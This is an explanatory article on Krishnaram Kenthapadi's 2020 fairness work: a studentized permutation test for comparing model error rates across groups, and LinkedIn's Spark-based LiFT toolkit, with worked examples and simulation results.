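# Krishnaram Kenthapadi, the LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit (LiFT) and permutation tests for fairness

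## Comparing a model's errors across groups, and the tools available before 2020

Krishnaram Kenthapadi is a computer scientist who worked at LinkedIn and then at Amazon's cloud business. In 2020 he co-authored two papers about measuring whether a machine-learning model works equally well for different groups of people. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) presents a statistical test for telling a real gap between two groups from one that chance alone could produce. *LiFT* (Vasudevan and Kenthapadi, 2020) describes the LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit, a software library that computes such gaps on very large datasets and includes the test.

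Cyrus DiCiccio led the first paper, which appeared in August 2020 at KDD, a data-mining conference. His co-authors were, in order, Sriram Vasudevan, Kinjal Basu, Kenthapadi and Deepak Agarwal. Vasudevan led the toolkit paper, with Kenthapadi as the only other author. It came out that October at another conference, CIKM. Both papers list Kenthapadi at Amazon, with a footnote that he did the work while at LinkedIn. DiCiccio probably contributed most to the statistical idea, since *Permutation Tests at Nonparametric Rates* (2021) lists a 2017 paper by DiCiccio and Joseph Romano among earlier repairs of this type of test.

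### The metrics, worked out from one table

In an invented example, a model predicts whether people will finish a training course. The people fall into two groups of 100, A and B, which could be men and women or any other two values of a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as gender or race, across which someone compares a model's behaviour. The course is over, so the true outcomes are known.

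| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, and the model predicted it (true positives) | 40 | 14 |
| Finished, but the model predicted they would not (false negatives) | 10 | 6 |
| Did not finish, but the model predicted they would (false positives) | 10 | 16 |
| Did not finish, and the model predicted that (true negatives) | 40 | 64 |

Prevalence is the share of a group's cases that are truly positive. Here that is the share who finished, 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of those positive cases that the model marks positive. It is 80% in group A (40 of 50) and 70% in group B (14 of 20), a gap of 10 points. The false negative rate is the share of positive cases that the model marks negative, 20% in group A and 30% in group B.

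Precision is the share of people the model marked positive who finished. In group A it was 40 of 50, again 80%. In group B it was 14 of 30, or 47%, which is 33 points lower. The false positive rate, the share of people who did not finish but were marked positive, was 20% in both groups (10 of 50 and 16 of 80).

Each of these gaps can serve as a fairness metric, a number that measures how differently a model treats or serves two or more groups. Some named fairness criteria require particular gaps to be zero. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions, which this model doesn't have, since its rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The model fails this criterion too, because only its false positive rates are equal.

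Many models output a score rather than a yes or no, and people often evaluate these with the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If two finishers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two non-finishers score 0.7 and 0.2, the finisher scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Predictive parity, as used here, means that people given the same score have the same real outcome rate, whatever their group. Sources use these terms inconsistently. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, call the same property calibration or test fairness, while *The Fairness Field Guide* lists predictive parity and test fairness as separate metrics, with predictive parity meaning equal precision.

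A developer cannot always satisfy all of these criteria at once. Suppose the model had caught 16 of group B's 20 finishers instead of 14. Equalized odds would then hold exactly, at 80% and 20% in both groups, but precision in group B would still be only 16 of 32, because group B has fewer finishers to find and more non-finishers to flag by mistake. Saleiro and colleagues cite the general result that if a score is calibrated and prevalence differs between groups, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across groups. The exception is a model that never errs. The best-known public dispute over fairness metrics involved this conflict. The news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, had unequal false positive rates by race. According to *The Fairness Field Guide*, other researchers found that COMPAS did satisfy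 predictive parity.

### When a gap may be chance

Group B's true positive rate is calculated from 20 people, so two more correct predictions among them would close the 10-point gap. Another 200 people from the same population would give a somewhat different gap with the same model, possibly in the other direction. The gap alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the model really serves group B worse.

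Statisticians handle this by starting from a null hypothesis, an assumption of no difference, and calculating a p-value, the probability under that assumption of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. A p-value of 0.03 therefore does not mean there is a 3% chance that the model is fair. If the p-value falls below a threshold chosen in advance, usually 0.05, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis.

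The threshold is the false alarm rate the analyst is willing to accept. This rate, also called the Type I error rate, is how often a test finds a difference when its null hypothesis is true. With a threshold of 0.05, it should be 5%, so a company that runs a hundred checks on models with no real gaps should expect about five false alarms. If the test is faulty and the true rate is 20%, the company will get about twenty, and its engineers will spend their time investigating problems that don't exist.

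### The classical permutation test

A permutation test finds out what chance can do by shuffling the group labels. It needs no formula for the metric's distribution, which is a large part of its appeal when the metric might be recall today and AUC tomorrow. With the table above and the gap in true positive rates, it goes like this:

1. Pool all 200 people, keeping each person's true outcome and prediction together.
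2. Shuffle the group labels, so that a random 100 people become "A" and the other 100 become "B".
3. Recompute the gap in true positive rates between these two made-up groups.
4. Repeat many times, say 1,000, and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

The resulting share is the p-value. For the invented table, about one shuffle in three produces a gap in true positive rates of 10 points or more in either direction, so the p-value is roughly 0.33 and the observed gap could easily be luck. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the gap in precision, because only a few shuffles in a thousand reach 33 points.

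In principle, the test goes through every possible ordering of the data. With 200 people there are too many orderings to go through, but a random sample of them is enough.

If the two groups' data follow the same distribution, the group labels carry no information, and the real labelling is no more likely than any shuffle to give a large gap. Its gap therefore lands among the top 5% of gaps 5% of the time. This holds for any metric and any sample size, with no approximation (apart from a technicality about ties), so statisticians call the test exact.

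### Two null hypotheses

In *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, Chung and Romano (2013) use P and Q for the distributions behind the two groups. The strong null hypothesis, P = Q, is that the groups' data follow the same distribution in every respect. For a model, DiCiccio and colleagues specify this as the joint distribution of the input features and the true outcomes. The weak null hypothesis, θ(P) = θ(Q), is that the groups have the same value of one chosen metric, θ, though they may differ in any other way.

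Someone checking a model for fairness nearly always cares about the weak null. In the invented table, the strong null is clearly false, because half of group A finished the course and only a fifth of group B did. The developer already knew about this difference between the groups and wants to know whether the model finds finishers equally well in both.

The classical test is inaccurate for that question, as the figures in the table show. If the model's true positive rate really is the same in both groups, at the pooled figure of 77% (54 of 70), the observed gap between 50 finishers in one group and 20 in the other would vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 11 points. Shuffling puts around 35 finishers in each group, and the gap between groups of equal size varies less, with a standard deviation of only about 10 points. The test therefore underestimates how much the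 gap varies by chance, which raises a nominal 5% false alarm rate to nearly 8%.

The one-point difference in spread does little harm here, but the problem gets worse as the groups grow less alike. For a plain difference of means, Chung and Romano note that it disappears in large samples if the two groups are the same size or have equal variances. Otherwise the false alarm rate can be far above the nominal level, or far below it, in which case the test misses real differences. Equal group sizes don't help with medians. They don't help with true positive rates either, because what matters is how many people in each group are truly positive, not that the invented groups have exactly 100 people each.

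An analyst can also make a worse error and name the wrong group as the disadvantaged one. This can happen when a test rejects the null hypothesis because the groups differ in spread, but the analyst reads the result as a difference in the metric.

For a simple proportion, such as the rate of positive predictions, the two hypotheses are equivalent, because yes-or-no variables with equal rates have equal distributions. DiCiccio and colleagues point out that true and false positive rates look like simple proportions but are not, because the number of cases in the denominator changes with every shuffle.

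The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling each group's data separately, with replacement, and measuring how much the gap varies across the samples. This does not assume the groups are alike, but unlike the permutation test, it is not exact when they are.

### What practitioners had by 2019

By 2019, toolkits had made it easy to compute the gaps between groups. The University of Chicago released the auditing toolkit Aequitas in May 2018 for policymakers as well as data scientists, with a web application for people who don't write code. IBM released AI Fairness 360 later that year. In *AI Fairness 360*, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) wrote that it had more than 71 metrics and nine algorithms for reducing bias, and argued that no single metric suits every context. Microsoft began a third project, the Fairlearn library, in May 2018, according to Weerts, Dudík and colleagues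 (2023) in *Fairlearn*, but didn't set out its initial scope until a report of May 2020.

To decide whether a difference between groups is too large, Aequitas divides one group's metric by a reference group's and accepts the result if it lies between a chosen limit and its inverse, for example between 0.8 and 1.25. In the invented table, the false negative rates are 30% and 20%, a ratio of 1.5, so the model fails. The true positive rates describe the same errors, but they are 70% and 80%, a ratio of 0.875, so the model passes. The rule doesn't take sample size into account, so it would give the same result for 200 people and for 200 million.

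The figure of 0.8 comes from the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines. The rule has less legal weight than toolmakers tended to assume. Raghavan and Kim (2026) write in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* that it does not define discrimination in law and that courts have generally refused to treat it as decisive.

LinkedIn's Vasudevan and Kenthapadi also thought that the public toolkits, including Aequitas and Fairlearn, seemed built to run on one computer, which made them hard to use on data spread over many machines. They developed LiFT to address this problem.

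They also wrote that only one other toolkit, FairTest, had a similar test of statistical significance. DiCiccio and colleagues went further, saying they could find no literature except FairTest on statistically testing whether a model is fair. That claim is too strong. *audit-AI*, a library from the hiring-assessment company pymetrics, runs Fisher's exact test, the z-test and the chi-squared test on groups' pass rates, and the LiFT paper lists it among existing tools. An example in its documentation has 4,000 people in four equal groups, with between 240 and 270 passing in each, and shows no significant difference. An early release of Aequitas, the University of Chicago's *The Bias and Fairness Audit Toolkit* (2018), also had a setting for a 0.05 significance level. The claim would be easier to defend if it were limited to permutation tests that work with many metrics. The standard tests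 in audit-AI compare pass rates, where the strong and weak hypotheses coincide, and have no obvious extension to metrics like AUC.

*FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) predates all of these libraries and treats unfair effects as software bugs. The tool searches for subgroups in which a protected attribute is associated with the model's output or errors, then tests each association on data held back from the search. It corrects the p-values for the number of tests, drops results above 0.05, and ranks the rest by effect size. For small subgroups, it uses permutation tests for p-values and the bootstrap for margins of error.

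The ranking by size matters because, with enough data, almost any difference is statistically significant. In a simulation of an office retailer's online pricing, FairTest compared about 494,000 people by income. The high price went to 6.1% of the poorer half and 5.7% of the richer half, with a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion. Among white Californians the figures were 8% and 4%, which is closer to something a company might want to fix. FairTest ran on an ordinary laptop and took 60 seconds for roughly a million simulated users, so a single machine could handle more data than the LinkedIn complaint might suggest.

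Tramèr and colleagues also tested whether FairTest could find disparities they had planted in artificial data, and it reported no others. But where they had planted no disparity, the outputs were random and independent of income. That is the strong null hypothesis, under which a permutation test is exact, so the check could not have caught a fault that appears only when groups differ in other ways, such as the one DiCiccio's team found in FairTest five years later.

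## 2020: a permutation test that allows groups to differ

DiCiccio and colleagues wanted a permutation test that would stay accurate under the weak null hypothesis, when two groups are equal on the chosen metric but differ in other ways.

### Why plain shuffling raises false alarms

To show the problem, DiCiccio and colleagues simulated two groups of 200 people. Each person in group A had an 80% chance of being truly positive, and each person in group B had a 20% chance. In both groups, the simulated classifier had a 90% chance of classifying each person correctly, whether positive or negative. The true false negative rate was therefore 10% in both groups, and any significant difference between them would be a false alarm. Over 10,000 repetitions, plain shuffling at the 5% level produced a false alarm 12.16% of the time.

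A short calculation accounts for nearly all of this. If a model misses a share f of positive cases, the rate observed among m such cases has a variance of f(1 − f)/m, which here is 0.09/m. Group A has about 160 positives and group B about 40. The variance of the gap between them is the sum of the two groups' variances:

0.09/160 + 0.09/40 = 0.0028

The standard deviation is the square root of that, or 5.3 percentage points. Most of it comes from group B, with its 40 positives.

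Shuffling deals the 200 positives out at random, so each made-up group gets about 100:

0.09/100 + 0.09/100 = 0.0018

That is a standard deviation of only 4.2 points. A 5% test on a roughly normal quantity rejects beyond 1.96 standard deviations, so shuffling puts the cut-off at 8.3 points when it should be 10.4. The gap actually exceeds 8.3 points about 11.7% of the time.

More data doesn't help, because with a hundred times as many people, both variances fall by a factor of a hundred and the cut-off is still too low by the same proportion. A company with 200 million users in each group would get the same 12%.

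The error can also go the other way. Suppose group A has 900 people, 10% of them positive, and group B has 100 people, 90% of them positive. Each group has 90 positives, but shuffling would give A about 162 and B about 18. If the false negative rate is again 10%, the shuffled gaps vary far too much, and an observed gap must reach nearly 15 points to count as significant, when 9 should be enough. The false alarm rate drops to about 0.1%, and the test misses real differences.

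### Studentizing the gap

The repair is to divide the gap by an estimate of its own standard deviation, which statisticians call studentizing. For false negative rates the studentized statistic is

S = (f_A − f_B) / √( f_A(1 − f_A)/m_A + f_B(1 − f_B)/m_B )

where f_A and f_B are the observed false negative rates and m_A and m_B are the numbers of positives. The analyst computes S for the real data and again for every shuffle, each time with the rates and counts of that particular shuffle.

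Suppose the observed gap in the simulation is 9 points, and the estimated standard deviations are close to their true values. Plain shuffling compares the 9 points with shuffled gaps that have a standard deviation of 4.2, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. Studentizing divides the observed gap by 5.3, which gives 1.7, and divides the shuffled gaps by about 4.2, which gives them a standard deviation of about 1. The p-value rises to about 0.09, so the test correctly finds no significant difference.

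This works because the statistic's shuffled and true distributions both approach the standard normal curve as the samples grow. A statistic is called asymptotically pivotal if its large-sample distribution doesn't depend on how the data in each group are distributed. A permutation test built on such a statistic is valid in large samples even when the groups differ.

The idea predates 2020. Chung and Romano credit Neuhaus, who worked on censored data, with realising that the right studentization could fix an invalid permutation test, and Janssen with extending this to means. In 2013 they contributed a general theorem, showing that shuffled data behave like samples from a mixture of the two populations and that studentizing corrects for this for a wide class of metrics. The test also stays exact when the two distributions are identical.

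A companion paper, *Asymptotically valid and exact permutation tests based on two-sample U-statistics* (2016), extended the theory to statistics built from pairs of observations, including the Wilcoxon rank test. AUC is one of these statistics, because it is the share of positive-negative pairs that the model puts in the right order. DiCiccio and colleagues prove that the shuffled gap in AUC can have the wrong variance, just as the gap in false negative rates can, and that dividing the gap by a consistent estimate of its standard deviation fixes this. They suggest DeLong's method, a standard formula for that estimate.

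Their theorem for false negative rates requires that both groups contain positive cases, and that the model is neither always right nor always wrong about them. It guarantees accuracy only in the limit and doesn't give a sufficient sample size. In Chung and Romano's simulations of medians, the studentized test sometimes needed a lot of data. They drew two samples from normal distributions with the same median but different spreads. With 13 and 21 observations, the studentized test had a false alarm rate of 14.6%, hardly better than the plain test's 15.2%. With 401 observations in each sample, the studentized test's rate fell to 5.3%, while the plain test's rose to 22.5%.

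Rates raise a similar worry. If a group has only ten positives and the model misses 10% of such cases, there is a 35% chance that the sample contains no misses. The formula then treats that group's rate as known exactly.

### Algorithm 1 and the shortcut in the code

DiCiccio and colleagues turned this into a general procedure, Algorithm 1, which needs no formula for the metric's variance:

1. Compute the gap in the chosen metric between the real groups.
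2. Estimate its standard deviation with the bootstrap, and divide the gap by the result.
3. Shuffle the group labels, then do the same for the shuffled groups, with a fresh bootstrap.
4. Repeat step 3 many times.
5. Report the share of shuffles whose studentized gap is at least as large as the real one.

If the statistic is already asymptotically pivotal, the bootstrap is unnecessary.

Step 5 of the printed algorithm calculates the p-value incorrectly. It counts the shuffles with a gap smaller than the real one, when it should count those with a gap at least as large, and it doesn't divide by the number of shuffles. A real gap larger than 950 of 1,000 shuffled ones would get a "p-value" of 950. The lines that compute the shuffled statistic also list group A twice and omit group B. These are presumably misprints, because the printed version could not have produced the reported results.

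*Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) gives the correct formula for the p-value, which counts the real labelling as one of the arrangements. If 30 of 999 random shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 31/1,000. The analyst compares absolute values to detect gaps in either direction.

Step 3 takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 shuffles and 1,000 bootstrap samples for each, the gap has to be calculated about a million times. The authors' code, written in Scala for the data-processing system Apache Spark, runs the bootstrap only for the real data and divides each shuffled gap by the standard deviation of all the shuffled gaps. This reduces the number of calculations to about 2,000. DiCiccio and colleagues say that the two methods give approximately equal estimates. The user chooses the number of shuffles. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi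 (2020) note in *The LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit (LiFT)* that more shuffles make the p-value less variable but take longer.

The shortcut divides all the shuffled gaps by the same number, so their order does not change. It is therefore equivalent to a plain permutation test in which the analyst first rescales the real gap. In the simulation, a real gap of 9 points would be rescaled to 7.2.

This shortcut keeps the large-sample guarantee but loses exactness. A permutation test is exact only if it treats the real labelling in the same way as every shuffle. Chung and Romano point out that a test can use a bootstrap estimate of the standard deviation and still be exact, but their argument assumes a new estimate for each shuffle. The shortcut uses one kind of estimate for the real gap and another for the shuffled gaps, so the test is not exact even when the two groups are identical. This conclusion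 comes from theory, not measurement. The loss is probably small in large samples, where both estimates are accurate, and larger in small samples, where exactness is most useful.

### How the test performed in simulations

The simulation study compared the studentized test with plain shuffling, a bootstrap, and FairTest's permutation test, which the study applied to the correlation between a protected attribute and a model's errors.

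| Simulated data | Test | How often it rejected at the 5% level | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal false negative rates, unequal prevalence | Plain shuffling | 12.16% | 5% |
| | Studentized shuffling | 4.86% | 5% |
| | Basic bootstrap | 10.78% | 5% |
| Errors uncorrelated with the attribute | FairTest | 75.08% | 5% |
| | Algorithm 1 | 4.28% | 5% |
| Errors dependent on the attribute, tested for independence | FairTest | 0.99% | At least 5%, ideally far more |
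| | Algorithm 1 | 5.01% | At least 5%, ideally far more |

The first two rows are the paper's best evidence. They differ only in whether the test statistic is studentized, and the gap between 4.86% and 5% is small enough to be chance error in 10,000 simulations.

The bootstrap result is less persuasive. DiCiccio and colleagues conclude from it that practitioners should prefer a permutation test, but they studentized the permutation test and not the bootstrap. Chung and Romano mention that studentizing is well known to improve bootstraps too, so the like-for-like comparison would have been with a studentized bootstrap. The bootstrap's 10.78% also has a different cause from plain shuffling's 12.16%. The bootstrap never mixes the groups, so its error should shrink as data accumulate, while plain shuffling would stay near 12% however much data there was. Here the bootstrap had only about 40 positives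 in group B, with about four misses among them.

### The comparison with FairTest

The 75% comes from an extreme example. DiCiccio and colleagues drew a protected attribute x evenly between almost zero and one, which they suggest could stand for a rescaled age. Each person's prediction error was random noise divided by x². The errors are as likely to be positive as negative whatever x is, so they are uncorrelated with x, but they are much larger when x is small. Among 2,000 simulated people, the one with the smallest x would typically have an error about a million times as large as that of someone whose x is near the middle of the range.

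The person with the largest error can decide the result alone. In the real data, that person is at the very edge of the age range, where an error has the greatest possible effect on the correlation. Shuffling usually moves the error to a less extreme age, where it has less effect, so the real correlation is stronger than nearly all the shuffled ones. The fault in FairTest's method is real, but few models make errors like these, and the 75% figure is little guide to how often FairTest raised false alarms in practice.

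A second reason for caution is that Tramèr and colleagues used permutation tests in their own experiments mainly for subgroups of up to 1,000 users, and faster approximations for larger ones. With 2,000 people, FairTest as they ran it would probably have used an approximation, which might also have failed, but not necessarily at the same rate.

In the last example, x is always at least 1 and the errors are again noise divided by x². The errors depend on x, because their spread shrinks as x grows, but their correlation with x is still zero. FairTest rejected independence only 0.99% of the time. Shuffling again misestimates the correlation's spread, but this time the estimate is too large. A rough calculation puts the true standard deviation at about four-fifths of what shuffling implies, which would give a rejection rate of a little over 1%.

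Algorithm 1 did better only in a technical sense. Its 5.01% rejection rate is what an analyst would get by ignoring the data and rejecting at random one time in twenty. DiCiccio and colleagues acknowledge that the test has little power here because its statistic, correlation, can't detect a change in spread. Tramèr and colleagues had also written that they did not aim to verify independence. The example therefore criticizes FairTest for failing at a task it was not designed for, and the new test doesn't perform that task either.

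DiCiccio and colleagues add that plain shuffling may lack the power to detect bias even with web-scale data. But with enough data, both the plain and studentized tests will detect a difference between two groups on the chosen metric. More data won't help either test detect a difference that the metric doesn't measure.

### A simpler exact test for rates

The paper's main example, the false negative rate, doesn't need studentizing if the analyst shuffles group labels only among the truly positive people, who are the only ones that count towards the rate. Every shuffle then keeps 160 positives in group A and 40 in group B. With those counts fixed, the rate is a simple proportion, for which the strong and weak null hypotheses coincide, so plain shuffling is exact at any sample size (or slightly conservative, because of ties). This is Fisher's exact test, which audit-AI already offered for pass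 rates.

The same approach works for false positive rates, with shuffling restricted to people whose true label is negative, and for precision, with shuffling restricted to people the model marked positive. It doesn't work for AUC, because no subset of people makes the groups interchangeable. Two groups can have the same AUC but very different score distributions, even among people whose true label is positive. Studentizing matters most for AUC and other metrics that aren't a share of some fixed set of people. It also lets an engineer run one routine for every metric, without working out the right subset each time.

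### Real data and the smallest detectable gap

DiCiccio and colleagues ran experiments on two public datasets of real data. COMPAS has 6,167 records of criminal defendants, labelled by whether they committed another crime within two years. Adult has 48,842 records from the US census, labelled by whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They split each dataset into about 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. On each, they trained a logistic regression, a simple standard model, using all the features except gender and race, which they kept as the protected attributes. For Adult, they also left out a survey weight. The models reached an AUC of 0.70 on COMPAS and 0.91 on Adult. They defined equalized odds as one of the criteria for these models.

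The Adult data shows that the imbalance in the simulation was realistic. The half of the dataset that Tramèr and colleagues had analysed contained 8,094 women, 876 of them high earners, and 16,327 men, 4,905 of them high earners. With the same proportions, a test set made up of 15% of the full dataset would have about 263 high-earning women and 1,470 high-earning men. After shuffling, these numbers would be about 575 and 1,160. If a model found high earners equally well among women and men, a plain permutation test at the 5% level would still find a difference more than 13% of the time, slightly worse than in the simulation.

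The same numbers give the smallest gap that a correct test could detect. If the model finds around 60% of high earners, the gap in true positive rates between women and men has a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so a gap of about 6.4 points is significant. A real difference has to be about 9 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Most of the uncertainty comes from the sample of 263 women, so adding more men to the test set would barely reduce it.

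Whether a gap is significant also depends on the threshold that turns scores into yes-or-no predictions. At a lower threshold, where the model finds 95% of high earners, a gap of about 3 points would be significant, because rates close to 100% vary less. Unlike FairTest, Algorithm 1 does not correct for the extra false alarms that come from trying many thresholds.

Gaps are harder to detect in COMPAS, because its test set has only about 925 people. Even if half of them had reoffended and were split evenly between two groups, a gap in true positive rates would have to reach about 9 points to be significant when the rates are near 50%. A non-significant result on data of this size is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair. Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many people, and with a hundred times as many, gaps of less than one point become significant.

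## 2020: the LiFT toolkit and its first three uses at LinkedIn

An analyst running any of these checks needs a table with each person's true outcome, model score and group. Producing that table was a large job at LinkedIn, which kept its data in files across many machines and retrained its models on a schedule. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi wanted a tool that could handle billions of records, that engineers could add to the retraining workflows, and that would also work for one-off analysis.

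They built LiFT on Apache Spark, open-source software that splits a dataset across a group of computers, has each one process its share, and combines the results.

### One run, from stored files to a report

An engineer writes a configuration file that gives the locations of the data, the names of the columns and the metrics to compute. LiFT then works through these steps:

1. Load the model's dataset, keeping only each record's ID, true label and score.
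2. Load the protected attributes from a separate dataset, keeping only the ID and the attribute.
3. Join the two tables by ID.
4. Cache the joined table in memory and on disk, so that later steps can reuse it.
5. Compute the metrics and write the report.

LiFT does not use the model's input features, so its running time hardly depends on how many there are. In LinkedIn's trials, the join took about half the time spent on fairness metrics. In the toolkit's documentation, Vasudevan and Kenthapadi warn that the standard job does not clean the data and assumes that both datasets store IDs in the same format.

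Most metrics are easy to compute across many machines. Each machine counts the true and false positives and negatives in its own share of the data, and Spark adds up the counts. This reduces millions of records to a few numbers per group, which a single machine can compare almost instantly.

LiFT can count this way without a threshold for the scores. If a truly positive person has a score of 0.7, LiFT adds 0.7 to the true positives and 0.3 to the false negatives. A group's "true positive rate" is then the average score of its positive members.

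The permutation test is harder to distribute because every shuffle needs the individual records. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi tried spreading the shuffles over several machines, but this made the test much slower because Spark plans a computation before running it, and planning so many parts took too long. Shuffling distributed data would also have sent large amounts of it across the network. LiFT therefore uses Spark to draw a random sample and runs the test on one machine.

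The researchers found that about 100,000 records gave the test enough statistical power, but they don't say how large a gap they wanted to detect. Suppose 2% of accounts are abusive and the sample is split evenly between two groups. Each group then has about 1,000 abusive accounts, and if the model catches around 90% of them, a gap in recall must be at least about 2.6 points to be significant. For a country with 1% of the accounts, each group would have only ten abusive accounts in the sample, and the gap would have to be about 26 points.

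An engineer can use LiFT to draw a sample with a larger share of positive records. This helps in measuring recall, but it distorts precision, which depends on the mix of positive and negative records.

### Four families of metrics

Some LiFT metrics measure how far the make-up of a dataset is from a desired make-up. If a dataset is 60% men and 40% women and the target is 50% each, the total variation distance is 0.1, half the sum of the two 0.1 differences. LiFT also offers the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences, which use logarithms of ratios.

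The only built-in reference distribution is uniform, with the same number of records for every combination of group and label. LinkedIn used three gender categories (male, female and unknown), so a perfect score would require a third of the records to have an unknown gender and half to be positive. For a model that looks for rare abuse, the distance would mostly reflect how rare abuse is. Engineers can supply a more sensible reference in their own code.

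LiFT reports demographic parity and equalized odds as gaps between each pair of groups. Before training there are no predictions, so it applies demographic parity to the labels, which gives the difference in prevalence. LiFT's guide to its metrics, *Model-level Fairness Metrics*, warns against optimizing for demographic parity directly, since a model could achieve it by accepting members of one group at random, at the same rate as the other group.

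**Inequality indices.** These summarize a "benefit vector", a list with one value for each group or person, such as each group's recall. The generalized entropy index, with the parameter LinkedIn used (0.5), is

G = (4/n) × Σ (1 − √(bᵢ/μ))

where n is the number of values, bᵢ is each value and μ is their average. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi trained a model on the Adult census data, with a true positive rate of 0.511 for women and 0.593 for men. The formula gives 0.0028, the value they published. For the false positive rates, 0.071 and 0.170, it gives 0.091.

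The index depends only on the ratios between the values, so it can get worse when every gap gets smaller. An example in *Model-level Fairness Metrics* compares three demographic parity gaps in the ratio 1:2:3 with three smaller gaps in the ratio 1:3:4. The smaller gaps are more unequal by this index.

LiFT uses permutation tests to check whether each pair of groups differs in AUC, precision, recall or another metric, including metrics that engineers write themselves. It reports each p-value with its standard error.

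### What LinkedIn had built by 2020

The paper's architecture diagram shows fairness checks and corrections at four stages: before training, during training, after training, and while the model is serving users. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi present this as the way such systems should work. In 2020, LiFT measured fairness only before and after training, because those were the points where they could plug extra code into LinkedIn's machine-learning system. It had no live monitoring, so it could not detect a model becoming less fair between training runs.

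The LiFT paper lists one method for correcting bias, a variant of an existing technique for adjusting the training data. It reports no results from this method, and the toolkit's later documentation does not include it among LiFT's capabilities.

### Three models and what LinkedIn learned

LinkedIn first used LiFT on three models, comparing results by gender and country.

| Model's purpose | Records | Features | What LiFT measured | Main finding |
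|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping members safe | 28 million | About 50 | Precision and recall | A gap for "unknown" gender in one country |
| Keeping members safe | 3.5 million | About 600 | Precision and recall | Unequal recall, equal false positive rates |
| Ranking on the Jobs platform | 23 million | About 130 | AUC, with permutation tests | No bias found |

The larger safety model seemed fair by gender, globally and within each country, except that in one country it was biased against people of unknown gender. The team found that LinkedIn had recorded very few people there as male or female and put everyone else in the "unknown" category. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi concluded that their metrics depended on the quality of the data, and that small samples give unreliable estimates. A significance test would have helped with the small samples, but they mention using permutation tests only for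 the Jobs model.

Better data on gender is hard to get. The paper notes that users may have to volunteer it, and that a company must control access to it and use it only for measuring and reducing bias. Inferring a person's gender or race is sometimes impossible or unethical, and it adds errors that the fairness estimates should take into account.

**Unequal recall.** The smaller safety model had equal false positive rates across genders but unequal recall. The authors explain this with an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to analyse COMPAS:

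FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

Here p is prevalence, FPR is the false positive rate and TPR is recall. The identity holds because precision determines the number of false positives per true positive, and prevalence determines the number of negative cases per positive case.

Suppose a model looks for abusive accounts in two groups of 100,000, with a precision of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.001 in both:

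| | 2% abusive | 4% abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive accounts | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Honest accounts | 98,000 | 96,000 |
| Honest accounts flagged | 98 | 96 |
| Abusive accounts flagged | 1,862 | 1,824 |
| Recall | 0.93 | 0.46 |

A precision of 0.95 means 19 correct flags for every false one. The two groups have nearly the same number of false flags, so they must also have nearly the same number of correct ones, although one group has twice as many abusive accounts.

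The identity does not determine which of the three metrics differs. In this example, recall could be 0.93 in both groups, with precision still at 0.95, if the false positive rate in the second group rose from 0.001 to 0.002, which is one more false flag per 1,000 honest accounts. Unequal prevalence therefore explains why LinkedIn's model could not be equal on all three metrics across the groups, but it doesn't fully explain why the difference appeared in recall. Which metric differs also depends on how well the model separates good accounts from bad ones in each group.

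The trade-off is more severe when positive cases are common. In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and recall were the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have to be about 63% higher for black defendants than for white defendants.

LinkedIn accepted the unequal recall. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi argue that equal precision gave members a good experience, and that a process involving human reviewers dealt with the cases the model missed. They publish no figures on whether this process worked equally well for each gender. They recommend that product, legal, policy and other teams join engineers in making such choices. They also recommend that a team track only a few metrics, since many metrics that seem to conflict can overwhelm developers.

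**Equal AUC.** The Jobs model put relevant results above irrelevant ones about equally well across genders and countries. But each group's AUC compares scores only within that group. If a model that ranks job candidates lowered every woman's score by 0.3, the AUC for women would stay the same, but women would fall down the combined list. The paper acknowledges many other notions of fair ranking, such as requiring the top results to represent all the candidates. It doesn't include the AUCs or p-values, so readers can't tell how large a gap the test might have missed.

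### A significant gap and a gap worth acting on

The Adult results are the only ones that the authors publish in numbers.

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.511 | 0.593 | 8.2 points |
| False positive rate | 0.071 | 0.170 | 10.0 points |

The p-value was 0.0 for both gaps. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi say the user must decide whether a significant difference is worth acting on. The answer depends on what the model is used for. If a company offered better credit terms to people it predicted to be high earners, both gaps would favour men. If a tax office used the same predictions to choose people to audit, low-earning men would face more needless audits than low-earning women.

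A p-value doesn't measure the size of a gap. With ten million real people in the same proportions as the Adult data, a gap in true positive rates of only 0.2 points would be statistically significant. That is two more missed cases per 1,000 high earners, which few companies would treat as urgent. With the roughly 7,400 people in the actual test set, the 8.2-point gap has a margin of error of up to 6.5 points, so the true gap could be below 2 points or close to 15. A confidence interval like this shows both the size of a gap and its uncertainty. The paper lists confidence intervals among the useful statistical tools but doesn't give any for its results.

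The p-value of 0.0 also needs care. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, point out that 1,000 shuffles cannot justify a p-value below about 0.001, because the real labelling must be counted along with the shuffled ones. The error matters most across many tests. In their example from genetics, 30,000 tests with 1,000 shuffles each would produce about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if there were no real differences. A company that tests several metrics for every pair of genders in every country can also end up running many tests.

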